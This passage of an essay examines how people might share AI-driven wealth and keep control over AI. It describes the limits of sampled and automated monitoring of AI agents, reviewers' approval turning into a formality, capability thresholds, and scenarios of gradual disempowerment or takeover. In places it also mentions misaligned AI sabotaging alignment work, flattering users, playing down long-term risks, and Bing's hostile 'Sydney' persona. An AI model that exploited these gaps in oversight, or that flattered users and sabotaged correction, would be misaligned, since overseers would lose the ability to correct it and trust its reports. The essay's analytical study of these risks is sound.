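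OpenAI called in April for a fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth. In July the Financial Times reported that Sam Altman had discussed giving the government 5% of OpenAI, and that he wanted Anthropic, Google and Meta to give up similar stakes. Artvoice's *OpenAI Has Proposed Giving The US Government A 5% Stake* says that OpenAI declined to comment and that a deal would probably need an act of Congress. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Proposes Handing Over Up To 5% Stake To US Government* puts the offer at 1% to 5%. Nothing seems to have come of it yet, as Mint's *'Maybe I should do it'* still described it in late November only as something Altman had reportedly discussed in July.

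President Trump has praised the general idea, saying that public ownership "almost becomes a partnership with the American public". *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026) reported in June that Trump planned to meet AI companies about it, but that no legal mechanism existed. In February 2025, Trump had ordered officials to draw up a plan for a sovereign wealth fund within 90 days. Sixteen months later, they had released no details, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026).

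His administration has nevertheless acquired stakes in 41 companies without approval from Congress, according to a Cato Institute analysis cited in CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*. Critics object that a government shouldn't own stakes in companies it regulates. According to Artvoice, the largest investment, about 10% of Intel, cost $8.9 billion and was worth $67 billion by July. The gain is about $170 per American, but Congress has passed no law entitling Americans to a payment from it. In November Trump said it was "probably not too late" for a stake in Nvidia too, though Mint found no sign of any talks.

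### What the stakes would pay

Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September 2026 that OpenAI was seeking a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. At that valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $70 billion, or about $206 for each of 340 million Americans. A fund that held this stake and paid out 4% of its value each year would send each of them about $8. The table compares this with larger stakes, taking $60,000 a year as roughly the pay of a typical full-time American worker.

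| Public stake | Value per American | Yearly payment at 4% | Growth needed to pay $60,000 | Years needed at 18% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of OpenAI | $206 | $8 | about 7,300-fold | 54 |
| 50% of OpenAI | $2,060 | $82 | about 730-fold | 40 |
| Sanders's whole $7 trillion fund | $20,600 | $824 | about 73-fold | 26 |

For the 5% stake to replace a wage, OpenAI would have to be worth more than $10 quadrillion, nearly ninety times what the world now produces in a year. The Sanders fund could replace a wage within a working lifetime, but only if its value grew 18% a year for 26 years, after making its payments. The American economy has grown about that fast only briefly, during the Second World War.

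These calculations are a little too pessimistic. Children would receive payments too, so a family of four would need only a quarter as much growth to get the same household income. If AI made most goods much cheaper, people could also live well on less than $60,000. Still, Americans who lost their jobs in the next few years couldn't live on any of these dividends.

### Cash payments and taxes on AI use

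In the interview with Patel, Imas points out that a guaranteed minimum income would protect people from the day it became law, while shares might take years to yield much. A universal basic income pays everyone the same amount, while a negative income tax pays less to people who earn more. Under a negative income tax that guarantees $12,000 and withdraws 40 cents for every dollar earned, someone without a job gets the full $12,000, someone who earns $10,000 gets another $8,000, and the payments stop at earnings of $30,000. Imas expects governments to need several of these measures at once.

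A basic income of $12,000 a year for every American would cost about $4.1 trillion annually, and income tax would raise less as wages fell, so the government would need another source of revenue. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose a tax on tokens, the fragments of text that language models read and write and that AI companies charge for. At a rate of 10%, a company would owe ten cents on each dollar of tokens it sold. Cloud providers would check the token count, since they run the models and already record how much computing their customers use. If they could not verify it, they would apply a standard rate based on average use, and as a last resort auditors would examine the model itself.

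The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, even if the data centre is abroad. This matters to Bridget, who has no claim on an American wealth fund. Britain could tax the AI services that people buy there, and a poor country with no AI companies of its own could do the same.

But Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, because a tax on business use might discourage investment. Bridget's insurer would therefore pay no tax on the system that replaced her, and neither would its customers, who buy insurance rather than tokens. To fund that basic income, a 10% tax would also need about $41 trillion of taxable sales a year, more than the entire output of the United States. Revenue would fall as tokens became cheaper, unless people bought enough extra tokens to make up the difference. A token tax could therefore help to fund a basic income, but could hardly fund all of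 it.

### The windfall clause

Companies could also promise to share their profits before they have any. Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues made the best-known proposal in *The Windfall Clause* (2019). An AI company would commit to donating a significant part of any profits so large that only an economically transformative breakthrough could explain them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, so it could reach people in countries that could never tax the company. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way, partly because taxes might not capture enough of a monopolist's profits.

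A promise to give away part of any windfall should be easiest for companies to make early, when each thinks it will probably never have to pay. The promise might also make them more careful. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) adds such a promise to a model of companies racing to build powerful AI. Because the winner has to give away part of the prize, the companies have less to gain from cutting corners on safety to win.

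A company might break or renegotiate the promise once it became expensive, and OpenAI's history gives some reason to worry. In 2019 it capped its investors' returns, at a hundred times their money for the earliest investors, and promised anything above the cap to its non-profit parent. In 2025 it abolished the cap and gave the non-profit an ordinary stake of about 26%. That stake may be worth a lot, but the non-profit no longer has a claim to everything above a limit, which would have mattered most if OpenAI made the enormous profits the cap was designed for.

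### What people would do with their time

Even a generous income would not give people anything to do. The philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses this problem in *Deep Utopia* (2024), which imagines a world with near-perfect technology and sensible politics. He thinks losing paid work is only the shallow part of the problem, because effort outside work might become pointless too. A drug could keep someone fit without exercise, an AI that knew her taste could choose better furniture than she would, and a robot might even be a better parent to her children.

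Bostrom nevertheless thinks people could live well. They could enjoy pleasure and beauty, do things for the sake of doing them, and set themselves goals that require their own effort. A golfer wants to get the ball into the hole with a club, so a machine that dropped it in for her would be no help. Other people can also give us purposes of this kind. If your friend wants you to sing at her wedding, a perfect recording of somebody else would not give her what she wants.

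The popularity of chess suggests that people can care a great deal about an invented goal, even when machines play far better and nobody would be worse off if they gave up when it became difficult. But most chess players also have jobs or families that depend on them, so it is less clear that games could fill a whole life.

Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel found that people in the Austrian village of Marienthal became apathetic after its textile factory closed around 1930 and left the community without work. The villagers had much more time to read but borrowed fewer library books. They were also poor and anxious, so it is hard to tell how much of their apathy came from the lack of work itself. Comfortable pensioners may be a better guide to life on dividends, and many seem to enjoy retirement, though most can look back on a career.

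### Who would enforce the claim

Imas worries about people with no labour to sell depending on elected officials for their basic needs, because the next government could stop the payments. He thinks shares would be safer because they are property. But a share is also a claim, and it has value only as long as courts uphold it and somebody enforces their judgments. The Sanders bill shows how far a legislature might go in changing what shareholders own. It would override company charters and halve the existing owners' stake in each company. If a tenth of Bridget's fund were in companies covered by the bill, she would lose about £2,500, and because she isn't American, she would receive none of the dividends.

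People could also lose ownership of capital without anyone breaking the law. A co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, a 2025 paper on how people might lose influence to AI, commented under Trammell and Patel's essay that AI systems would probably end up owning the capital, because rapid change would create new kinds of assets and AI would be much better than people at identifying the valuable ones. Thompson doubts that today's property law would survive in a world with such capable machines.

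Irwin and colleagues fear that a government funded by taxes from AI would lose its reason to look after its citizens, as some oil states have. They want the tax in place before that happens. But a government that no longer needed its citizens could keep collecting the tax and stop sharing the money with them.

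## The view that people will remain the ones who decide

A dividend or a benefit is safer if the people who receive it also have a say in the rules. Some writers expect they will. Machines would do the work, but people would choose the goals, judge the results and answer for them. Fortune (2026) reported in September that OpenAI already describes its own research this way, with people still setting the priorities and deciding whether to "scale, pause, or deploy" its systems.

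Some people would reserve such decisions for humans on moral grounds, as Susskind noted. The economist Patrick Francois gives a more practical reason.

### Why machines would still need instructions

Francois (2019), in *Comment on "Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth"*, supposes that machines do everything better than people, including inventing better machines, and that there is a reliable way to shut down any machine that starts acting against human interests. He thinks people would still have a great deal to do, because goals go out of date.

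In 2035 a country might tell its machines to maximise human welfare. By 2050 its citizens might want to protect other mammals too, because they have learned more about animals' brains or just changed their minds. The machines would by then have spent 15 years redesigning the economy for a goal that gave animals no weight. Somebody would have to find out what the machines had been doing, explain it to the voters, work out what the voters now wanted, and change the instructions. Machines could help with all of this, but Francois thinks they could not take it over, because the question is whether to replace the goals they are working towards.

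One could instead tell the machines to do whatever people want at the time. The computer scientist Stuart Russell proposed something similar in *Human Compatible* (2019), where a machine starts out unsure what people want and keeps learning from what they do. Francois would reply that a society has no single set of wants. He cites a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, who proved that no method of combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Imagine three voters:

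| Voter | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Health | Wildlife | Wealth |
| Ben | Wildlife | Wealth | Health |
| Carla | Wealth | Health | Wildlife |

Two of the three prefer health to wildlife, two prefer wildlife to wealth, and two prefer wealth to health. Whatever the machines put first, a majority would rather have something else. The theorem shows that more intelligence wouldn't make the choice purely technical, which gives citizens a reason to want to make it themselves. It doesn't show that people would choose better than machines, because parliaments face the same problem.

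Francois expects most of the remaining human labour to be work of this kind, but there may not be much of it. Britain has roughly 55 million adults, and if each spent one paid day a year on these questions, the work would equal about 250,000 full-time jobs, less than 1% of present employment. The specialists who study the machines and inform everyone else would add to this.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect a larger shift. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI with the machines of the Industrial Revolution, which took over much manual labour and left people to operate and supervise them. They predict that a growing share of jobs will consist of controlling AI and specifying exactly what it should do. But they doubt AI will surpass people by as much as the word "superintelligence" implies, and they expect it to spread over decades. Their comparison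 works best while people can still judge the result, as a crane operator can see whether the load has landed in the right place.

### What it means to be in control

Suppose Bridget's insurer hires her back to oversee the system that replaced her. She might approve each decision before the insurer pays or refuses a claim. To do this well, she must understand every claim well enough to spot a mistake. The arrangement saves time only if checking a decision is easier than making it, as it often is. For example, a mathematician may need years to find a proof that a colleague can check in a week.

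She might instead set the goals and rules, such as how much doubt justifies refusing a claim. She would no longer need to know about particular claims, but she would have to foresee each rule's effects and check whether the system follows it. A rule meant to reduce fraud could also deny money to honest customers who fill in forms badly.

Or she might hold only the right to stop or replace the system. This takes the least understanding of the system, just as a voter can help remove a government without having read any of its bills. But Bridget would need trustworthy evidence that something had gone wrong, and the system would have to stop when told to. She would also need a replacement, because if the insurer has no human assessors left and no other system, switching off its AI means that no claims get paid.

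Laws on human oversight can be vague about how well people must understand the systems they oversee. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to be able to understand its capabilities and limitations, but sets no standard for that understanding.

### Too much work to check

Approving actions one by one is the first of these arrangements to become impractical, because there are so many actions. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, about 30,000 AI agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August 2026. Suppose each agent took one consequential action a minute and a reviewer could check one a minute. Reviewing every action would require 30,000 reviewers at any time, or 126,000 employees working 40-hour weeks, because the agents run around the clock. Reviewing a random 1%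 sample would require 300 reviewers at a time.

The assumed pace is plausible. Anthropic analysed more than a billion agent decisions that month, or about 0.75 per agent per minute if both figures cover the same agents. Many of these decisions were presumably trivial.

A sample is good at finding bad habits and poor at finding single disasters. If an agent makes the same mistake $n$ times, the chance that a 1% sample includes at least one instance is

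$$1 - 0.99^n$$

Reviewers who check a random 1% of actions have a 50% chance of catching a repeated mistake at least once by the time it has happened 69 times, and a 95% chance by the time it has happened 300 times. But a mistake that happens only once has a 99% chance of escaping review, which matters a great deal if nobody can undo it. Reviewers can improve these odds by concentrating on the riskiest actions, if they know which those are.

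Anthropic leaves most of the checking of agents' actions to automated systems. One monitor screens each action before the agent carries it out, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000. A second system flags roughly 100,000 records of agents' work each week for further automated review, and people see about 50 of the most serious cases, or one for every 4.5 million decisions. So people at Anthropic mostly set the rules and deal with exceptions, and they depend on automated systems to select the cases they review.

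The same shift has happened at an ordinary software company. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026. A colleague normally reads each code change a developer submits before it goes into the product. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of changes per engineer, and the company reached it in ten months. By the end of the study, AI was writing about 90% of the changes. The number of changes had roughly tripled since early 2025, while the number of reviewers had grown by only half.

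Humans reviewed 68% of changes, down from 89%, and commented on 21%, down from 39%. Automated review rose from about 19% of changes to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three changes a month, but silently approved roughly twice as many as before. Reviewers may have read some of these changes carefully before approving them, though they had less time for each.

The code did not get noticeably worse, and developers later reversed a slightly smaller share of the changes than before. He and colleagues warn that this measure misses many defects and outages, as well as code that will be hard to maintain. They also studied only one company, which was unusually keen on AI. Perhaps some of the old reviews were unnecessary, or perhaps the damage will show up later. Either way, the company's managers had little visible reason to bring the reviews back.

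### How approval becomes a formality

Human review also costs money. Suppose an AI agent costs $2 an hour and a person who checks all its work costs $20. A company with full review then pays $22 an hour, 11 times as much as a rival with none. A company that checks only 1% of the work pays $2.20, so it would save just 20 cents an hour by dropping review. Waiting for approval also slows the work. Aguirre (2023), in *Keep the Future Human*, thinks superintelligent systems could run hundreds of times faster than people. At a hundred times human speed, a one-minute wait is like 100 minutes for a person.

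A company can keep a human reviewer, and may prefer to so that it has someone to blame. It can still give her more and more to approve until she stops reading what she approves.

There are signs of this inside the AI companies. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam as saying, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and the reason is a mystery. The paper concludes that approval without comprehension is meaningless. This goes a little too far, because signing off on work still makes somebody answerable for it, and the paper also cites experiments in which people checked more carefully when they felt accountable. But reviewers may also get worse at the job. In randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, developers who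 learned a new programming library with AI's help understood it less well and were worse at finding bugs than those who learned it without AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less worried about competition. They argue that businesses have their own reasons to keep AI under control, because a poorly controlled system makes too many errors to be worth using. This is persuasive when the company quickly sees the errors and is harmed by them, but less so when the harm falls on other people or takes years to appear.

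It also fails if the machine makes fewer mistakes than its reviewer. Suppose Bridget disagrees with a superintelligent assessor on 100 claims, and the assessor is right about 98 of them. Her insurer would do better to ignore her, and if she knew her record, she might defer to the machine herself. Approval would then become a formality even without competition. She would still have good reason to set the rules, because the machine's better record at judging claims doesn't show how generous an insurer should be.

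### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

If people can control only what they can roughly understand, one remedy is to stop AI from getting too far ahead of them. The limits in OpenAI's statement of 30 November 2026 are meant to do this, and they could rise when safeguards improve or "as human capabilities grow". The statement's other principle is that a developer should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each new capability threshold. Shared standards would also answer the objection about competition, since a company would no longer fall behind for being careful.

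Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover* quotes Altman as saying he doesn't want to be a Labrador, which may have a very pleasant life but doesn't run it.

The thresholds would depend partly on perplexity. A language model reads a text one token at a time and assigns a probability to each possible next token. If it gave the $N$ tokens that actually came next the probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_N$, its perplexity is

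$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln p_i\right)$$

Lower perplexity is better. A model that always predicts the correct token with certainty has a perplexity of 1, while one that always splits its probability equally among ten tokens, including the correct one, has a perplexity of 10.

OpenAI publishes the logarithm of this number, measured on its own unpublished code. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives scores of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began to answer long-standing questions in mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, they correspond to a choice between 2.7, 2.5 and 2.1 equally likely tokens. Small improvements in the score have come with large gains in ability. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed the measure on 22 November. He expects more new abilities to appear between 0.7 and 0.68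 but doesn't know what they will be, so a limit in that range would be a precaution.

Perplexity has serious weaknesses as a basis for limits. Companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare. The measure also covers only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores although they came out almost three years apart, because OpenAI made most of its progress in that period by training models to reason. A limit just beyond GPT-4's score would have allowed all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges several of these problems in his post, and OpenAI wants to use other tests as well.

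Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a model is ahead of people. In a 2022 Redwood Research experiment, human volunteers were worse at predicting the next token than even a small version of GPT-3, even though that model could do hardly any human jobs. AI overtook people on this measure years ago, so somebody would have to decide by other means which score is too far ahead.

The first threshold would therefore depend on monitoring, which developers now do partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out as it works. Brockman warns that this may become less useful as models do more of their computation without writing it down. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) cites a Reuters report that Pachocki's proposal did not specify what monitoring would have to achieve before developers could go further,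 or who would verify it. The later statement doesn't settle either question.

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits", which would test the people instead of the model. An independent auditor would pick a piece of AI research and ask the staff responsible to explain it without any help from AI. Together, they would need a thorough understanding of how it is designed and how it behaves, but not of why the underlying model behaves as it does, since nobody in the industry can fully explain that. If they failed, work that depends on the research would stop until they could explain it. A team that failed repeatedly would lose its permission to release anything.

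This ties the limit directly to human understanding. But the audits would slow a company down relative to competitors that didn't adopt them, so they would probably have to be compulsory. They would also rule out research that nobody could follow, which might include some of a superintelligence's most valuable work. People don't always need to understand how something works to judge it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked, because they could see its effects on patients. A drug designed by a superintelligence could go through the same trials as any other, but a new constitution or defence strategy would be harder to test that way.

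Both kinds of limit apply only to those who accept them. Republic World's *'I Love Technology but I Love People More'* reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for legislation on the same day as OpenAI's statement.

### Advisers that work for the user

People might also keep up by using AI themselves, as developers already do when reviewing code. In *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), 79% of developers reported using it to understand the changes they were reviewing or to guide their review. Someone who knows no law can still defend her interests in court if she has a good lawyer. In the same way, Bridget could ask an AI adviser what a new rule on insurance claims would mean for her and whether the government's account of it was true.

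The lawyer is useful because she works for her client, but most people would probably rent their advisers from the companies whose systems they want to check. Even if the company was honest, an adviser built on the same model as the system it was checking might share that system's blind spots. OpenAI's staff have this problem. One of its researchers, who writes as roon, says they have little choice but to ask one copy of Astra to read another's work. Competing advisers would help, because a disagreement between them would show Bridget where to look more closely, as it does when a court hears experts from both sides. But if they all agreed, she would have to take their word for it.

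Advisers are probably most useful for setting goals. Bridget can't check a superintelligence's forecast of a policy's effects, but she knows better than most advisers whether she would want them. Francois adds that the advisers would need human guidance of their own, because their instructions can also go out of date.

### Human enhancement

OpenAI would let the limits rise as human capabilities grow, but it doesn't say what would count as growth. If those capabilities include what people can do with AI tools, each better model might raise the limits by making people more capable, and so justify a still better model, even if nobody's own understanding had improved.

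The other possibility is to improve people themselves, but the known methods are slow. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom estimated in 2014 that parents who chose among ten embryos might raise their child's IQ by up to about 11 points, if geneticists became much better at predicting intelligence. The child would then take about twenty years to grow up. Brain implants could work faster, but so far they have mainly restored lost abilities, for example by letting paralysed people type, and have not made healthy people better at reasoning. A superintelligence might invent something better, but people would have to judge its first proposals before their own brains had been improved.

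Enhancement could also divide people. If only a tenth of the population could follow what the machines were doing, the rest would depend on that tenth much as everyone would otherwise depend on the machines.

### Which people would decide

Francois imagines nearly every citizen taking part in the decisions, but only in what he calls inclusive societies, where everyone shares the income from the machines and has a say in what they do. Elsewhere, the machines' owners might keep the decisions to themselves. He points out that the Soviet elite ruled for decades after losing the people's cooperation, even without intelligent robots.

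In one future that Anthropic considers, according to The Decoder, humans still set the direction, while a company of 100 people does the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) says that people around the world should decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems, but admits that the company did not know how to design a process for this. OpenAI's statement of November 2026 still leaves it to "society" to decide how far superintelligence should exceed human intelligence, and proposes no procedure. If the 100 people at such a company decided this among themselves, humans would still be in control, but everyone else would have no more say than if the machines had decided.

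## The view that people will lose their influence

Most people could lose their influence without a coup or an AI turning against its owner. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes how this might happen in small steps, as companies, governments and audiences each replace people with AI because it is cheaper or better. Humanity could end up "unable to meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes", perhaps permanently, and might die out.

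### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues think today's institutions are fairly well aligned with what people want, partly because people control them explicitly, by voting, striking or refusing to buy things, and partly because institutions can't run without human labour and thought. A shopper can buy a coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas wanted wages, and because she earned a wage herself. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the American economy, and workers receive about 60% of its income. The economy mostly serves humanity as long as people are both its workers and its customers, even though few of them are trying to make it do so.

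The explicit controls depend on this need for people. A strike works only if the employer needs the strikers, and a boycott only if the boycotters have money. Bridget keeps her vote when she loses her job, but if machines did the work, a government that ignored an election would have less to fear from strikes, unpaid taxes and soldiers who refuse to obey.

The full argument consists of six claims, and some have much better support than others.

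| Claim | Support offered | What remains assumed |
|---|---|---|
| Economies, cultures and states mostly serve people, but not automatically | Past regimes have seized property, revoked rights and committed genocide | Little |
| They serve people partly because they need them | Research on taxes, armies and schools | That this need matters more than votes and laws |
| As the need shrinks, so does people's influence | A comparison with states that live on oil | That AI can do nearly every job, and that laws and habits won't hold by themselves |
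| AI will pursue harmful rewards more effectively than people do | Addictive media | That nobody changes the rewards |
| Trouble in one institution spreads to the others | Cases such as the tobacco industry's lobbying | That bad influence spreads more easily than good |
| People end up disempowered, perhaps for ever | Mostly an inference from the other five | That people don't reverse the process in time |

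Kulveit and colleagues state their second claim, that states stay aligned with their people because they need them, with varying confidence. At one point they write that this need "may be even more significant" than elections. Elsewhere they say that it accounts for most of the alignment between a state and its people, and that institutions have stayed aligned only because they needed human participation. Their evidence supports the cautious version better than the strong one. If elections and courts matter much more than this need, people could lose their jobs and keep most of their influence.

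### Taxes, soldiers and laws

A government that taxes wages gains when its citizens earn more, so money spent on schools partly pays for itself. As wages shrink, so does the most that a government can raise from them. Irwin and colleagues quote a formula by Korinek and Lockwood for this maximum:

$$\max \frac{\text{labour tax revenue}}{\text{GDP}} = \frac{1-\alpha}{1+\varepsilon(1-\alpha)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the share of national income that goes to the owners of capital, and $\varepsilon$ measures how strongly taxable work shrinks when the tax rises. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, a government could raise at most 46% of national income when workers earn 60% of it, 9.5% when they earn 10%, and about 1% when they earn 1%.

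The government could tax AI profits instead, and might become richer. But its revenue would no longer depend on whether Bridget was educated, healthy or willing to work. Once she lives on benefits, cutting them saves the government money without reducing its tax revenue. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which can neglect its citizens because its revenue comes from oil.

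Rulers also need people to enforce their decisions. If a government mistreats its soldiers and police, or their families, they may lead an uprising or decline to stop one. Individual soldiers can also refuse an order to fire on a crowd. Replacing soldiers and police with machines could remove both risks, and AI surveillance could let a government find the organisers of a protest before it began. In principle, engineers could preserve part of this check on rulers by building military systems that refuse unlawful orders. But somebody would have to decide which orders count as unlawful, and a government that controlled the software could quickly change that definition.

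One worry is that people would stop understanding the law. Politicians might ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and what existing law says. Judges might use the same systems to interpret those laws. Most people already need a lawyer in court, so at first this would be a difference of degree. It would become more serious if lawyers couldn't follow the law either, because then nobody could tell whether a ruling was a mistake.

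### How one loss leads to another

Kulveit and colleagues think culture could change in a similar way. They treat ideas, stories and customs as things that compete to spread. Until now these have spread only through people, so a belief that ruined everyone who held it tended to die out with them. AI systems can also create ideas and pass them on, so such a belief could now survive.

A harmless early case is Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. People wrote about Sydney online, their writing ended up in the training data for later models, and a few lines of prompting can now get some of those models to behave like Sydney. But people chose to write about Sydney because they found it interesting, so the case doesn't yet show a culture that runs without people.

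Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections that let healthy institutions correct others can also do harm. Governments regulate markets and newspapers criticise governments, but a company that replaces its workers earns more, and can spend the money on lobbying for rules that make replacement easier. Current rules already favour replacement a little, since an employer has to pay payroll taxes and a minimum wage for a person but not for an AI. Expectations could add to the pressure. If students think AI will soon do accountancy, fewer will train as accountants, and firms will have more reason to automate the work.

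Attempts to repair one institution can also overload another. If the state shares out AI profits, people depend on it for their income just when it needs them less. If the state protects people from AI propaganda, it gains power over what they may read. Giving voters more direct control over the state would help only as long as their opinions were their own.

This is the most original part of the argument, but it shows only that harm can spread between institutions. Good influence can spread too. Prosperous, well-informed voters might elect a government that keeps companies in check, which would help them stay prosperous and well informed. Kulveit and colleagues expect the harm to outweigh the good because companies, states and individuals all have their own reasons to use more AI. That is plausible for companies in fierce competition, but less so for a government with a comfortable lead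 over its rivals.

### Relative and absolute disempowerment

People suffer relative disempowerment if they stay well off but control a shrinking share of what happens. If people's total income doubled while the economy grew fiftyfold, and AI systems directed the rest of the spending, people could buy twice as much as before but would direct only 4% of the economy. Kulveit and colleagues give the example of Indigenous cultures in North America. Many Indigenous artists have better tools and larger audiences than their ancestors had, and ties between tribes have grown stronger, but these cultures are marginal within the modern states around them.

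Absolute disempowerment means people struggle to meet even basic needs, or lose basic freedoms, in a society that is rich overall. Suppose Bridget receives £15,000 a year in benefits and spends £12,000 on food, heating and rent. If the owners of data centres bid up the price of land and energy until the same things cost £30,000, she can no longer afford them, even though the country is producing more than ever.

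It is harder to say how bad relative disempowerment would be. Kulveit and colleagues consider it an enormous loss even if nobody's standard of living falls, because humanity could no longer direct resources to goals it chose. Somebody who mainly wants a comfortable life might not mind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that this assessment depends on a moral judgment about which kinds of influence matter. It also reserves the term "permanent disempowerment" for cases where people have no realistic way to regain their influence, and denies that dependence on AI necessarily leads to such cases. By that standard, a country that relied on AI for everything but could still vote to change course would not be permanently disempowered.

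The AI researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues cite, wrote in 2024 that he saw a 50% chance of humanity going extinct as a result of gradually ceding control to AI. This was a personal judgment, and many people who share the general worry would give a much lower number.

### The intelligence curse

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, start from a similar observation but focus more on what powerful people and organisations would want. In their account, states and companies care about ordinary people because they bring in money, through taxes and profits, and can affect who holds power, through votes or the threat of revolt. A government builds schools partly because educated citizens pay more tax, and a technology company offers free meals because its engineers could leave. If AI did the work, people would no longer bring in money and would have less influence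 over who holds power. The "curse" is that the powerful would then lose their incentive to invest in anyone else.

Drago and Laine expect companies to begin by hiring fewer junior staff, which is easier than dismissing people. Layoffs would follow and move up the hierarchy until only the top executives were left, and some boards might replace those too. Human workers could lose their jobs even if people still preferred them. Parents may always want human teachers, for example, but Drago and Laine doubt that governments would still pay for schools that no longer produced taxpayers.

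The two accounts differ most clearly over who ends up with power. Kulveit and colleagues describe a drift that nobody needs to intend and that could eventually leave even politicians and shareholders powerless. Drago and Laine mostly expect owners and officials to stay in charge, at least for a while, and to neglect everyone else. Their best default outcome resembles a richer and more unequal Norway, where everyone lives well but nobody without inherited capital can change much. Their worst outcome is extinction, where the two accounts overlap.

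As remedies, Kulveit and colleagues recommend measuring and limiting AI's influence and strengthening human institutions. Drago and Laine put more weight on building AI that makes workers more productive instead of replacing them, and on giving people control of their own AI systems, so that the powerful continue to need ordinary people. That need would be hard to sustain if, as Restrepo expects, compute eventually becomes so plentiful that people's work hardly matters to the economy.

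Losing a reason to invest in people also does not create a reason to harm them. In a much richer economy, supporting everyone would cost so little that even mild goodwill might be enough. Drago and Laine answer that a country paying a basic income out of taxes on AI could fall behind its rivals. Suppose an economy grows by 18% a year if it reinvests everything it can, and by 16.2% if it gives a tenth of that money to its people. After 30 years, a country that reinvested everything would be almost 60% larger than one that shared. A lead of that size could matter in a war, but it would hardly force the smaller country to abandon its citizens, and the cost of supporting them at a fixed standard of living would shrink every year as a share of output.

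Drago and Laine accept that an incentive doesn't guarantee an outcome, because laws and cultures are slow to change. But they think incentives determine the outcome in the long run, because states that follow them outcompete states that ignore them.

### Pensioners, children and slaves

Many people already have rights without doing paid work. British pensioners vote in large numbers, and governments of both main parties have been reluctant to cut the state pension. This suggests that usefulness is not the only source of power.

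But pensioners live among workers who have elderly parents and expect to grow old themselves, and the state that pays their pensions still needs taxpayers. Their example shows that a group can keep its power after it stops working while others still work, but it is much weaker evidence about a country where nobody works.

Children are a weaker counterexample, because they have rights but hardly any power. Adults protect them out of love, and to some extent because they will grow up to be workers. If AI systems looked after people in the same way, those people would still be disempowered in Kulveit and colleagues' sense.

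Usefulness doesn't guarantee power either. Enslaved people did much valuable work and had almost no say in how their owners used it. Workers get influence from being able to refuse to work, which takes legal freedom and usually cooperation with other workers. The argument should therefore be that people lose one important source of power when nobody needs their work. Whether they lose power altogether depends on how well their other sources of power survive without this one.

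### Everyone, or everyone but a few?

The researcher Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), accepts that most people could lose influence but doubts that everyone would. If wages vanish, he argues, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, competition from newly built systems might push their pay down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He also argues that honest AI would warn the few dozen people who lead the main governments and AI companies if they were losing control, and he finds it hard to see why they would let that happen. He guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

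A co-author of the paper has replied that formal authority can long outlast real authority. Britain's tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, but the king has almost no say over the taxes it collects. Presidents and chief executives might end up in the same position, signing whatever their institutions' systems put in front of them. Those systems might obey the institution perfectly and still not serve the person at its head.

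The history of the British monarchy also supports Davidson's case. Charles I fought a civil war to keep his powers and was executed, and James II fled the country in 1688. Both saw what was happening, and today's rulers would presumably resist too, but their resistance might protect only themselves. Bridget would have lost her influence whether it passed to a few hundred people or to machines, though a human elite could later decide to share its power.

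Davidson also thinks that mild misalignment would not last, because people would use millions of AI systems to try to fix it. Those systems would be either aligned enough to fix it or misaligned enough to sabotage the work. In the second case, the danger would be an ordinary AI takeover. David Duvenaud, another co-author, has conceded that gradual disempowerment may be a subset or extension of the alignment problem.

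Davidson tried to make the best case against his own view and found it stronger than he had expected. He imagines about 20 frontier developers and hundreds of smaller firms selling AI that doesn't seek power but flatters its users and plays down long-term risks. People who use it get ahead, so they adopt beliefs that justify using it. Some customers insist on truthful AI, but the others take their warnings as insults. This scenario depends on people choosing comfortable advice over accurate advice, which they often do already.
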